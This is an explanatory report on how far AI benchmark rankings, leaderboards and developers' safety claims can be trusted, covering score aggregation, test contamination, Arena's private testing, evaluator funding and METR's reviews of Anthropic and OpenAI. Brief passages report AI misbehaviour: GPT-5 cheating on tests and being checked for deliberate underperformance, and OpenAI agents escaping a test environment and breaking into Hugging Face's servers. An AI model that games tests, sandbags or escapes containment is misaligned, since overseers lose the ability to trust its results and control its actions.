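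Some benchmarks combine only the rankings from each task, so Arrow's theorem, a result about elections, applies to them. Under this theorem, no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on whether a third is running. On these benchmarks, adding a weak model can change which of two strong models comes first.

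Other benchmarks, including the Intelligence Index, average the scores themselves. They avoid that problem but depend on how widely the scores on each test are spread. Suppose that an index gives equal weight to two tests, and that the results are:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 55 | 57.5 |
| Model A, after a change that halves its lead on test 1 | 70 | 40 | 55 |

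After the change, A still scores higher on test 1 and B on test 2, but B now has the higher average. An evaluator could cause such a change by adding easy questions that both models answer correctly. Artificial Analysis makes a similar choice when it decides which range of AA-Briefcase ratings to convert into points.

Zhang and Hardt measured how much the order of the models differs between a benchmark's tasks, which they called diversity, and how easily trivial changes alter the overall ranking. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse ones were also more sensitive to trivial changes. An index is stable if all its tests rank the models in the same order, but then any one of them would give the same ranking. Using tests that measure different things gives the index more information but makes its ranking depend more on the designer's decisions.

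V5.0 is a diverse index. When it launched, Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests, Astra led two, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led one. No model led all nine, which would have guaranteed it first place under any set of weights.

A later paper by Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), suggests that some disagreement between tests comes from uneven preparation. The researchers gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings were then much more consistent across benchmarks. This makes the optimization explanation for the open-closed gap more credible in general, because familiarity with a test can change a model's rank. But the method measures what a model could do after training, while customers mostly use models without training them further. It also requires training the model, which outsiders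 usually can't do with a closed one.

### When does a lead mean something?

On v5.0, Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Astra 57. This difference is too small to show that Opus 5.5 is better, since it is within even the narrower margin for repeated runs. Rounding alone could turn a difference of a few hundredths into a whole point. A lead of four points or more on the same version is probably too large to be due to which tasks the tests happen to contain. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place with 65, about six points more than the previous leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. That lead is good evidence that Fable 5.2 was better at the mix of work in the index.

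A different mix of tests can still reverse a large lead. Fable 5.1 led Astra by almost five points on v4.1.1, but Astra led by seven on v5.0, and both leads were probably too large to be chance. Readers can check how much a lead depends on the weights by looking at the individual test results. Suppose that model A leads by three points overall, with a 20-point lead on one test and a 10-point deficit on another. Moving 10% of the index's weight from the first test to the second would erase A's overall lead. Artificial Analysis moved more than 10% of the weight in each of its three main revisions that autumn.

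A model's rank also depends on the reasoning effort used. OpenAI's Astra scored 57 on v5.0 at maximum effort, 52 at medium and 43 at low. At medium effort it was still ahead of Fable 5.1's best score of 50, but at low effort it was three points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro's headline score.

Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared, even for the same developer's models. On the v5 tests, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 50 and Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November, an improvement of about 15 points. Fable 5.1 had scored 66 on an earlier version in early September, so comparing that score with Fable 5.2's 65 would make the newer model look slightly worse.

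Adding or subtracting a fixed number doesn't convert old scores to new ones. Between v4.3 and v5.0 of the index, at the same maximum effort, Astra rose from 53 to 57 and Fable 5.1 fell from 53 to 49. GLM-5.3 fell from 44 to 32. Minor updates can also affect models unevenly. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed only some graders and the banking test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one moved by 2.7.

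These breaks make the index a poor record of progress over several years. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard on AI, stopped using the Intelligence Index in November because v5 had new scores only for the latest models. It switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which keeps all models on one scale.

Artificial Analysis introduced its own solution, the Progress Index, alongside v5.0. It uses a similar method to Epoch AI's and covers major models released since November 2022. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses the Progress Index to chart progress over time and the gap between open and closed models, and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models.

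## Can developers influence independent results?

A developer can influence a score that someone else produces by training a model for the test, choosing which version to submit, or paying the organization that runs the test. There is good evidence that training and selection have changed published results. The public evidence on payments shows a motive to alter scores, but no case where a score was altered.

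### Learning the test

Some preparation for a benchmark is useful. A developer that sees its model fail at spreadsheets can train it on more spreadsheet work, which helps customers as well as the score. But if the developer writes thousands of tasks in a benchmark's format, or tunes the model to what the grader rewards, customers may gain little. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for contamination with the test's own questions.

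Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis told Latent Space that models have become exceptionally good at competition mathematics. The reasoning has some use in programming, he said, but the two skills don't improve at the same rate. The only remedy he sees is to keep building new tests.

It is easier to detect that a model has memorized a test than that it has practiced for one. The benchleaking paper examined four open-weight base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to hold a conversation. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same test set, in order and with the correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it reproduced 96% of the problems word for word with their official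 solutions, including a misspelling ("examble"), while DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9%.

The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among the four models. This correction is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorized. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, ERNIE scored 91.2% before the correction and 17.2% after it. It had leaked 80.1% of the problems, so its accuracy on the rest was:

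17.2 / (100 − 80.1) ≈ 86%

That is only about five points below its original score. Some of the remaining problems may also have been in the training data, so the 86% may be inflated too. The experiment proves that ERNIE had memorized the test, but not that it would otherwise have come last.

A similar problem affects Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index and on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came first. Software checks hidden from the model determine whether it passes a task. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that it would go on to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden check uses.

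Music textbooks also give ranges for these voices, so one match proves little. The comparison with the previous model, Kimi K3, is stronger evidence. An automatic judge found that K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks while solving them normally, and K3 on only one. When the researchers started the reasoning for the models, K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on six. In an earlier audit that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model kept following the hidden rule, which good guessing would not explain.

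If Kimi solved all nine tasks by recall, its Terminal-Bench score was about 14 percentage points too high and its index score about 1.4 points too high. Without recall, it would have scored about 53% on Terminal-Bench, below GPT-6 Astra's 59%. This doesn't show that Moonshot cheated, since test files posted online can enter training data by accident.

A model trained on test questions doesn't necessarily have a suspiciously high score. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of French and English models, some of them deliberately trained on test data. Those models matched the leading models of their size but did not far exceed them. They also improved by up to 17 points on tests left out of the training data, so training on leaked questions can raise a model's scores on other tests too.

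All the models in these experiments have open weights. Developers of closed models rarely offer their base models or let outsiders write the start of a model's reasoning, so outsiders cannot repeat the strongest checks on them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) audited six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, through public interfaces. A text-matching method flagged 13.8% of 513 questions from the exam MMLU as contaminated, and Reddy estimated that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the subject. Text matches are much weaker evidence than a model writing out the test. Open-weight developers may look worse partly because outsiders can detect contamination in their models more easily.

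### New versions of old questions

Researchers can also test a model on altered versions of published questions. A model that has learned the skill should do about as well on both versions, while one that has memorized the published questions should do worse on the altered ones.

In MaxxBench, Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software benchmark. When the benchleaking researchers ran both versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The drops could come from the models' familiarity with the original tasks or from the changed tasks being harder. Measuring how much comes from familiarity would require a comparison with a model that had never seen the originals.

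Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used the answers of 47 open-weight models to 3,691 questions from four older tests, in the original wording and in paraphrase. On one test, HellaSwag, paraphrasing lowered the scores of even clean models by about 21 percentage points. A study without a baseline from clean models would have mistaken this drop for widespread cheating. They subtracted this kind of shift when they estimated contamination.

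The models ranked almost identically on the two sets of questions, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The ranking on a third set, of new, unpublished questions, had a correlation of 0.972 with the original ranking. The method can detect large leaks. One model deliberately trained on the GSM8K test fell 17 places when the researchers paraphrased that test's questions.

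In a simulation, the leaderboard changed meaningfully only when leaks gave half of the models an advantage of about 16 percentage points on half of the questions. Among the real models, 95% of estimated differences were 3.5 points or less. Leaks that help every model equally raise all scores without changing the ranking.

This is reassuring about older models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, on short questions, but less so about the models of late 2026, whose exposure seems to vary much more. ERNIE reproduced 80% of GSM8K and DeepSeek's base model reproduced 0.8%, a difference that could change a ranking.

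Closed models appear in a comparison by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, which replaced its FrontierCode benchmark with new tasks in October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the scores of six models on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
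| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The models were within eight points of one another on the old version and are 22 points apart on the new one. Developers may have tuned the weaker models to the old tasks. But the new tasks are also harder, with reference solutions that change 67% more files on average, and that alone could have widened the gaps. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

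### What a secret test can't prevent

A held-out test set blocks the most common kind of leak. ERNIE could hardly have memorized HumanEval's official solutions if nobody had published them. Secrecy is less effective against the developer of a closed model, because the developer always receives the questions during the test.

To exploit the test questions sent to its model, a developer would have to keep them, recognize them among ordinary traffic and work out the answers. Arena's users keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed set of questions to collect, but a developer can still learn what users tend to ask. A developer that serves its own model to Arena can collect every prompt the model receives. Under Arena's policy in early 2025, a developer whose model was hosted by a third party could request only 20% of the data from that model's battles.

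Keeping test questions private also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Outsiders couldn't look for the errors in FrontierMath's private problems, and had to wait for Epoch AI to find them. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, acknowledges that its results are harder to reproduce because it keeps its test set private and publishes only sample questions.

Some benchmarks keep only a small share of their tasks private. In MirrorCode, from Epoch AI and METR, models rebuild 25 programs without access to the source code. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the creators published 22 of the targets and kept three private. Three programs are too few for a precise comparison with the other 22. The targets are open-source, so a model may have seen the original code during training. The creators' first checks suggested that memorization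 was not the main reason for the models' success, but the creators could not rule out that it helped.

A developer can still train a model on tasks similar to those in a private test, because a few published examples are enough to show what the tasks look like. A good score on the private questions is therefore strong evidence that the model hasn't memorized the answers, but weaker evidence that it will do as well on other kinds of work.

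### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer can also gain from chance if it may submit several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Suppose that ten versions are equally good, and that an evaluator measures each with a standard error of 10 rating points. The developer publishes the highest rating, which on average is about 1.54 standard errors above the true one:

expected excess = 1.54 × 10 ≈ 15 points

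The excess grows slowly with the number of versions:

| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best, in rating points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

On Arena's scale, a model with a true lead of 15 points wins only about 52% of its contests. Users would hardly notice the difference, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that some developers were doing this on Chatbot Arena, as Arena's leaderboard was then known. They analyzed about 2 million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To trace unnamed models to their makers, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the website in early 2025. They found ten private versions from Google, none from academic groups, and 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama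 4 release, or 43 counting Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that Arena showed their model to users less often than it showed closed models.

As an experiment, they also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena in March 2025, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, got 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

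LMArena, as Arena was then called, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their ratings was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can discard the lower rating benefits from that noise. With margins of about 20 points, the higher of two identical copies' ratings would be about 6 points too high on average.

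LMArena had a better case against the study's simulation, objecting that the researchers had chosen the spread of ratings arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues reported in one place that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. These results require different spreads, with standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively. LMArena estimated that a developer that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as users cast new votes.

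New votes reduce the effect of luck on a rating. If Arena combines 1,200 votes from private testing with 3,600 cast after release, an excess of 15 points due to luck shrinks to about 4. New votes don't remove a real difference between versions. If a developer tests 27 different versions and releases the one that users like best, the model deserves its rating in the sense that users do prefer it. The rating doesn't show whether the model is also better at anything else.

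The study also complained that Google's and OpenAI's models took part in so many contests that each company received an estimated 19% to 20% of all the test prompts. LMArena replied that open models had received 40.9% of the contests, not the 8.8% that it attributed to the study. The study had estimated 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for models whose data and code are also open, which together make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

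The researchers trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data to measure how much it helped. As the share of Arena data rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test modeled on the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. The experiment shows that Arena data can help a model on similar questions, but it doesn't measure how much any developer gained on the real leaderboard.

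Whether access is fair is also disputed. LMArena said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It added that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But a policy open to every developer still favors companies with enough versions to test.

### Llama 4 Maverick, 2025

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised a rating of 1417 on Arena's leaderboard, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the announcement, Meta attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version". Willison first took this to be the released model in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction.

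Meta had customized the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard to please human voters. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version gave longer answers full of emoji, while the released model was more concise. The Decoder reported that the customized version fell from second to fifth when Arena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting. When Arena added the downloadable model, it ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

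Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized. Meta said in its defense that it had built the experimental version to explore how to improve chat. It had also labeled the version "experimental" from the start, so the substitution was not secret. But readers took the rating to be the released model's, and for several days they had no independent rating to correct that impression.

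The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, describes a developer, evidently Meta, that had tested 27 private model versions on Arena before one appeared in second place. This is the clearest known case of a developer changing what an independent ranking showed the public, even though the votes were real and Arena counted them correctly.

### Arena's rules since then

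Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every result, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to a few versions at a time, such as three. Arena did neither. By September 2025, its policy explicitly allowed developers to test several versions before release (LMArena, 2025). Arena still reports those results only to the developer, which can also withdraw a version during the test.

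Arena did change how it treats the version a developer releases. It had first planned to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The September policy changed the label to "preliminary" and applied it to any model that had collected votes before its release, until the model had enough new votes. Arena also ended its general rule of showing higher-scoring models more often. Its current policy is to show all public models about equally often, with some adjustments.

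By April 2026, a developer could get a model listed on Arena shortly before its release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires the developer to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and to release it within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score and tests again. The policy doesn't explain how Arena would detect a difference. Artificial Analysis tries to solve this problem with its mystery shopper policy.

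Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the rules, keeps these conditions and no longer mentions a developer's right to choose the standing instructions for its public model. A repeat of the Maverick case would now break a written promise. A developer may still test many versions in private and choose the one that voters prefer, as long as it releases that same version.

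### Who pays the evaluators?

Artificial Analysis gives subscribers reports on questions such as whether to rent chips or pay for a hosted model. It also runs private benchmarks for AI companies and sometimes designs tests to a customer's specifications. It doesn't accept payment for a place on its public website, and George Cameron told Latent Space that "you can't pay us for better results". This policy forbids selling scores, but Artificial Analysis still has an incentive to keep paying customers happy.

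Some investors in Artificial Analysis have ties to the developers it ranks. The company names eight backers, including Adam D'Angelo, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. A company profile on the job site Standout links Nat Friedman to Meta and Daniel Gross to the developer Safe Superintelligence. Two other backers are connected with outlets that report on the company. Andrew Ng founded DeepLearning.AI, and Shawn Wang, known as swyx, conducted the Latent Space interview.

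Hill-Smith said in that interview that the company works to ensure "no one can manipulate" its results. No public evidence shows that an investor or customer has changed a result. The autumn 2026 revisions of the Intelligence Index helped GPT-6 Astra but didn't consistently favor OpenAI. Outsiders can also check some of the company's results against those of other evaluators. Artificial Analysis measured Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, and Cognition measured it at 26.3%. Such a comparison would expose an invented score, but not a favorable choice of tests or weights, where a biased evaluator would have the most freedom.

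Arena depends more heavily on the companies it ranks. In January, LMArena (2026) said it earned money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Its sales were then running at $30 million a year. By June they had reached $100 million, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, a summary of a TechCrunch report from October. Arena has raised at least $450 million in three rounds since May 2025, and its investors will expect those sales to grow.

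This gives Arena a strong reason not to offend large developers, but nobody has shown that a customer bought a better rating. The private testing that Singh and colleagues described and the Maverick case both predate Arena's first commercial product, launched in September 2025, so sales of that product can't explain them. Arena has also published some of the votes and the code that turns votes into ratings, which would make crude manipulation of the calculation risky.

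Developers pay Vals AI to test their models. According to Inc. Russia, Vals co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to a student paying the College Board to take the SAT. The comparison works only if the customer can't influence the marking or suppress a bad result. Vals keeps its test questions secret, which prevents cheating but also means that the public has to trust the marking. Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in Arena, led Vals's latest funding round of $40 million. Here too, there is evidence of an incentive but not of influence on the results.

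### When an AI company pays for the test or writes it

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath is a more serious conflict of interest, because OpenAI got access to the test as well as a financial relationship with the tester, Epoch AI. Epoch AI should have disclosed this arrangement earlier, whether or not OpenAI misused the problems, because contributors might have refused to take part and readers might have judged the scores differently.

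The 50 problems whose solutions Epoch AI planned to withhold from OpenAI offer a check, but a weak one. Suppose that a model solves about a quarter of them and a quarter of the other 250. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

An unfair advantage of less than about 13 points on the problems OpenAI had seen could therefore look like chance. A larger held-out set would have made the check much more convincing.

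No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or influenced a score Epoch AI published. Epoch AI's score for o3 was far below the one OpenAI had announced, so the funding did not lead to a flattering result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later solved most of the hardest problems without any known access to the solutions. Still, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used its access.

Google DeepMind's funding of the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index raises less concern. Members of DeepMind's safety team also worked on the paper, but Epoch AI says the index is independent and that it holds full rights to it. The code is public, so anyone can check whether the formula favors Google's models. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places in November 2026. Google could still influence the index through the choice of benchmarks, but there is no sign that it has.

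AI companies also write tests that independent evaluators run. Cognition, which sells coding agents and trains its own models, wrote FrontierCode. That test accounts for 15% of v5.0 of the Intelligence Index. A company that writes a test knows best what earns a high score, and may define good work in a way that suits its own product. The result here is evidence against such an advantage, since Cognition's model, SWE-2, came last of the six on the new version.

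Artificial Analysis relies on such tests in other indices too. Its Cyber Index, which measures how well agents find and fix security flaws, combines three open or partner-contributed benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched it with an alliance whose partners include Nvidia and IBM, both of which develop models. The Artificial Analysis Decision Index also includes a tool-use test from Nvidia. There is a good reason to accept tests from companies that use AI agents every day, because they can write more realistic tasks than an outsider could. Readers can allow for the conflict of interest by checking whether a company's models rank much higher on its own test than on similar tests by others.

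## How far can outsiders check a developer's safety claims?

Outsiders can check a capability score by running the test again. Safety claims are harder to check because they often concern things outsiders can't see, such as how a model behaves without its filters, what AI agents do inside the developer, or how fast the developer is building its next model. An evaluator may need an unfiltered version of the model, internal records or several weeks of access before release, which only the developer can provide.

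Many safety claims also say that something rarely happens, which a short test can't establish. Suppose that an agent does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks. The chance that an evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks sees nothing wrong is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

If a type of failure occurred about once in 10,000 tasks, a developer whose agents had carried out a million tasks would have about 100 examples in its records. An outsider who could read those records would learn far more than one who could only run new tests.

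### System cards and risk reports

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. A system card usually covers the model's general abilities, dangerous abilities such as hacking, and how reliably the model follows its safety rules. The developer writes the card and decides which outside results to include. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes only a few, such as capability scores from Cursor and Surge AI.

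An outside test can depend partly on the developer's word. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. METR caught many cases of cheating, but concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. METR could not have got that assurance from the model's answers alone.

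Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover the company's overall situation more than any single model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the August 2026 report because Anthropic had disclosed alarming information it could have withheld, assuming that the company had not silently left out the worst.

METR has reviewed parts of these reports, sometimes harshly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

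The terms of METR's reviews in 2026 varied a good deal:

| Review | What METR could use | What the developer could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on the risks of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March | Information from the four companies | Redact | Made no redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted them |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Redacted nothing |
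| Automated research section of the same report, November | The private report and other internal data | Redact non-public information | Made some redactions; METR described all those that mattered |
| Speed of research at Anthropic, November | Internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the terms of the pilot. The October review was the narrowest of the four. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report itself and called their review "relatively lightweight". After Anthropic commented, they made minor changes to the wording and method but did not change their conclusions. A reviewer who expects a veto may write more cautiously, even if the company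 never uses it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The answer matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can learn to control them.

Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with staff. In a few cases, it withheld information it considered too sensitive. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

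METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement behind this judgment used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
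|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis, which adds newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers, not just Anthropic | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The published interval leaves out much of the uncertainty, since it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers: Anthropic's early models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

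Nobody could have made the main estimate from public models alone. It includes three models that Anthropic had not released, whose training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that with only the released models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace.

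METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to. It therefore relied on scores that Anthropic had measured with its own harnesses, largely on private tests. METR could inspect sample tasks and graded answers, which would have helped it spot crude errors. But the assessment was independent only in its analysis and conclusions, because its most important numbers were developer-reported scores.

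### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed, with wide uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

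Employees' own estimates of their productivity were much higher. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if it were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up far less, because some steps don't get any faster. Suppose that half the time needed to improve a model goes into work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half into waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten. The overall speedup would be:

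1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times

METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. It also warned that the tests favor work that is easy to check, so the results may overstate how much more useful the models have become.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

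METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say which findings relied on redacted evidence.

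Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish called the details commercially sensitive and argued that publishing them would give rivals "a roadmap" and worsen the risks that worried METR.

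This is a plausible reason, and Anthropic did let METR publish a conclusion that was awkward for the company, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. But readers can't tell whether a given redaction protects a dangerous secret, a commercial one or the company's reputation. Another evaluator or a government body could read the full version in confidence and report whether it supports METR's conclusions. Thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

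Anthropic also controlled what METR could investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Anthropic had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

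### Did Anthropic's August report understate the speedup?

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public August report said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two also seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

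METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in these estimates. Anthropic's public statement was accurate if its central estimate was right, but readers would have taken it to mean that the company was safely below the threshold, when Anthropic wasn't sure of that.

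Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not what it had observed in current models.

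### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR also depends on employees who can speak to it freely. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that several of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. METR's main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher.

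On October 1, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company had opened an investigation after a September article described the design of its new model, Astra. OpenAI suspected the three of sharing details of its model designs with an outside safety researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from The Wall Street Journal, adds that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with the outside researcher.

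OpenAI says its investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an earlier statement, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organization. It has not published its evidence.

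The researchers reject this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property, and the researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

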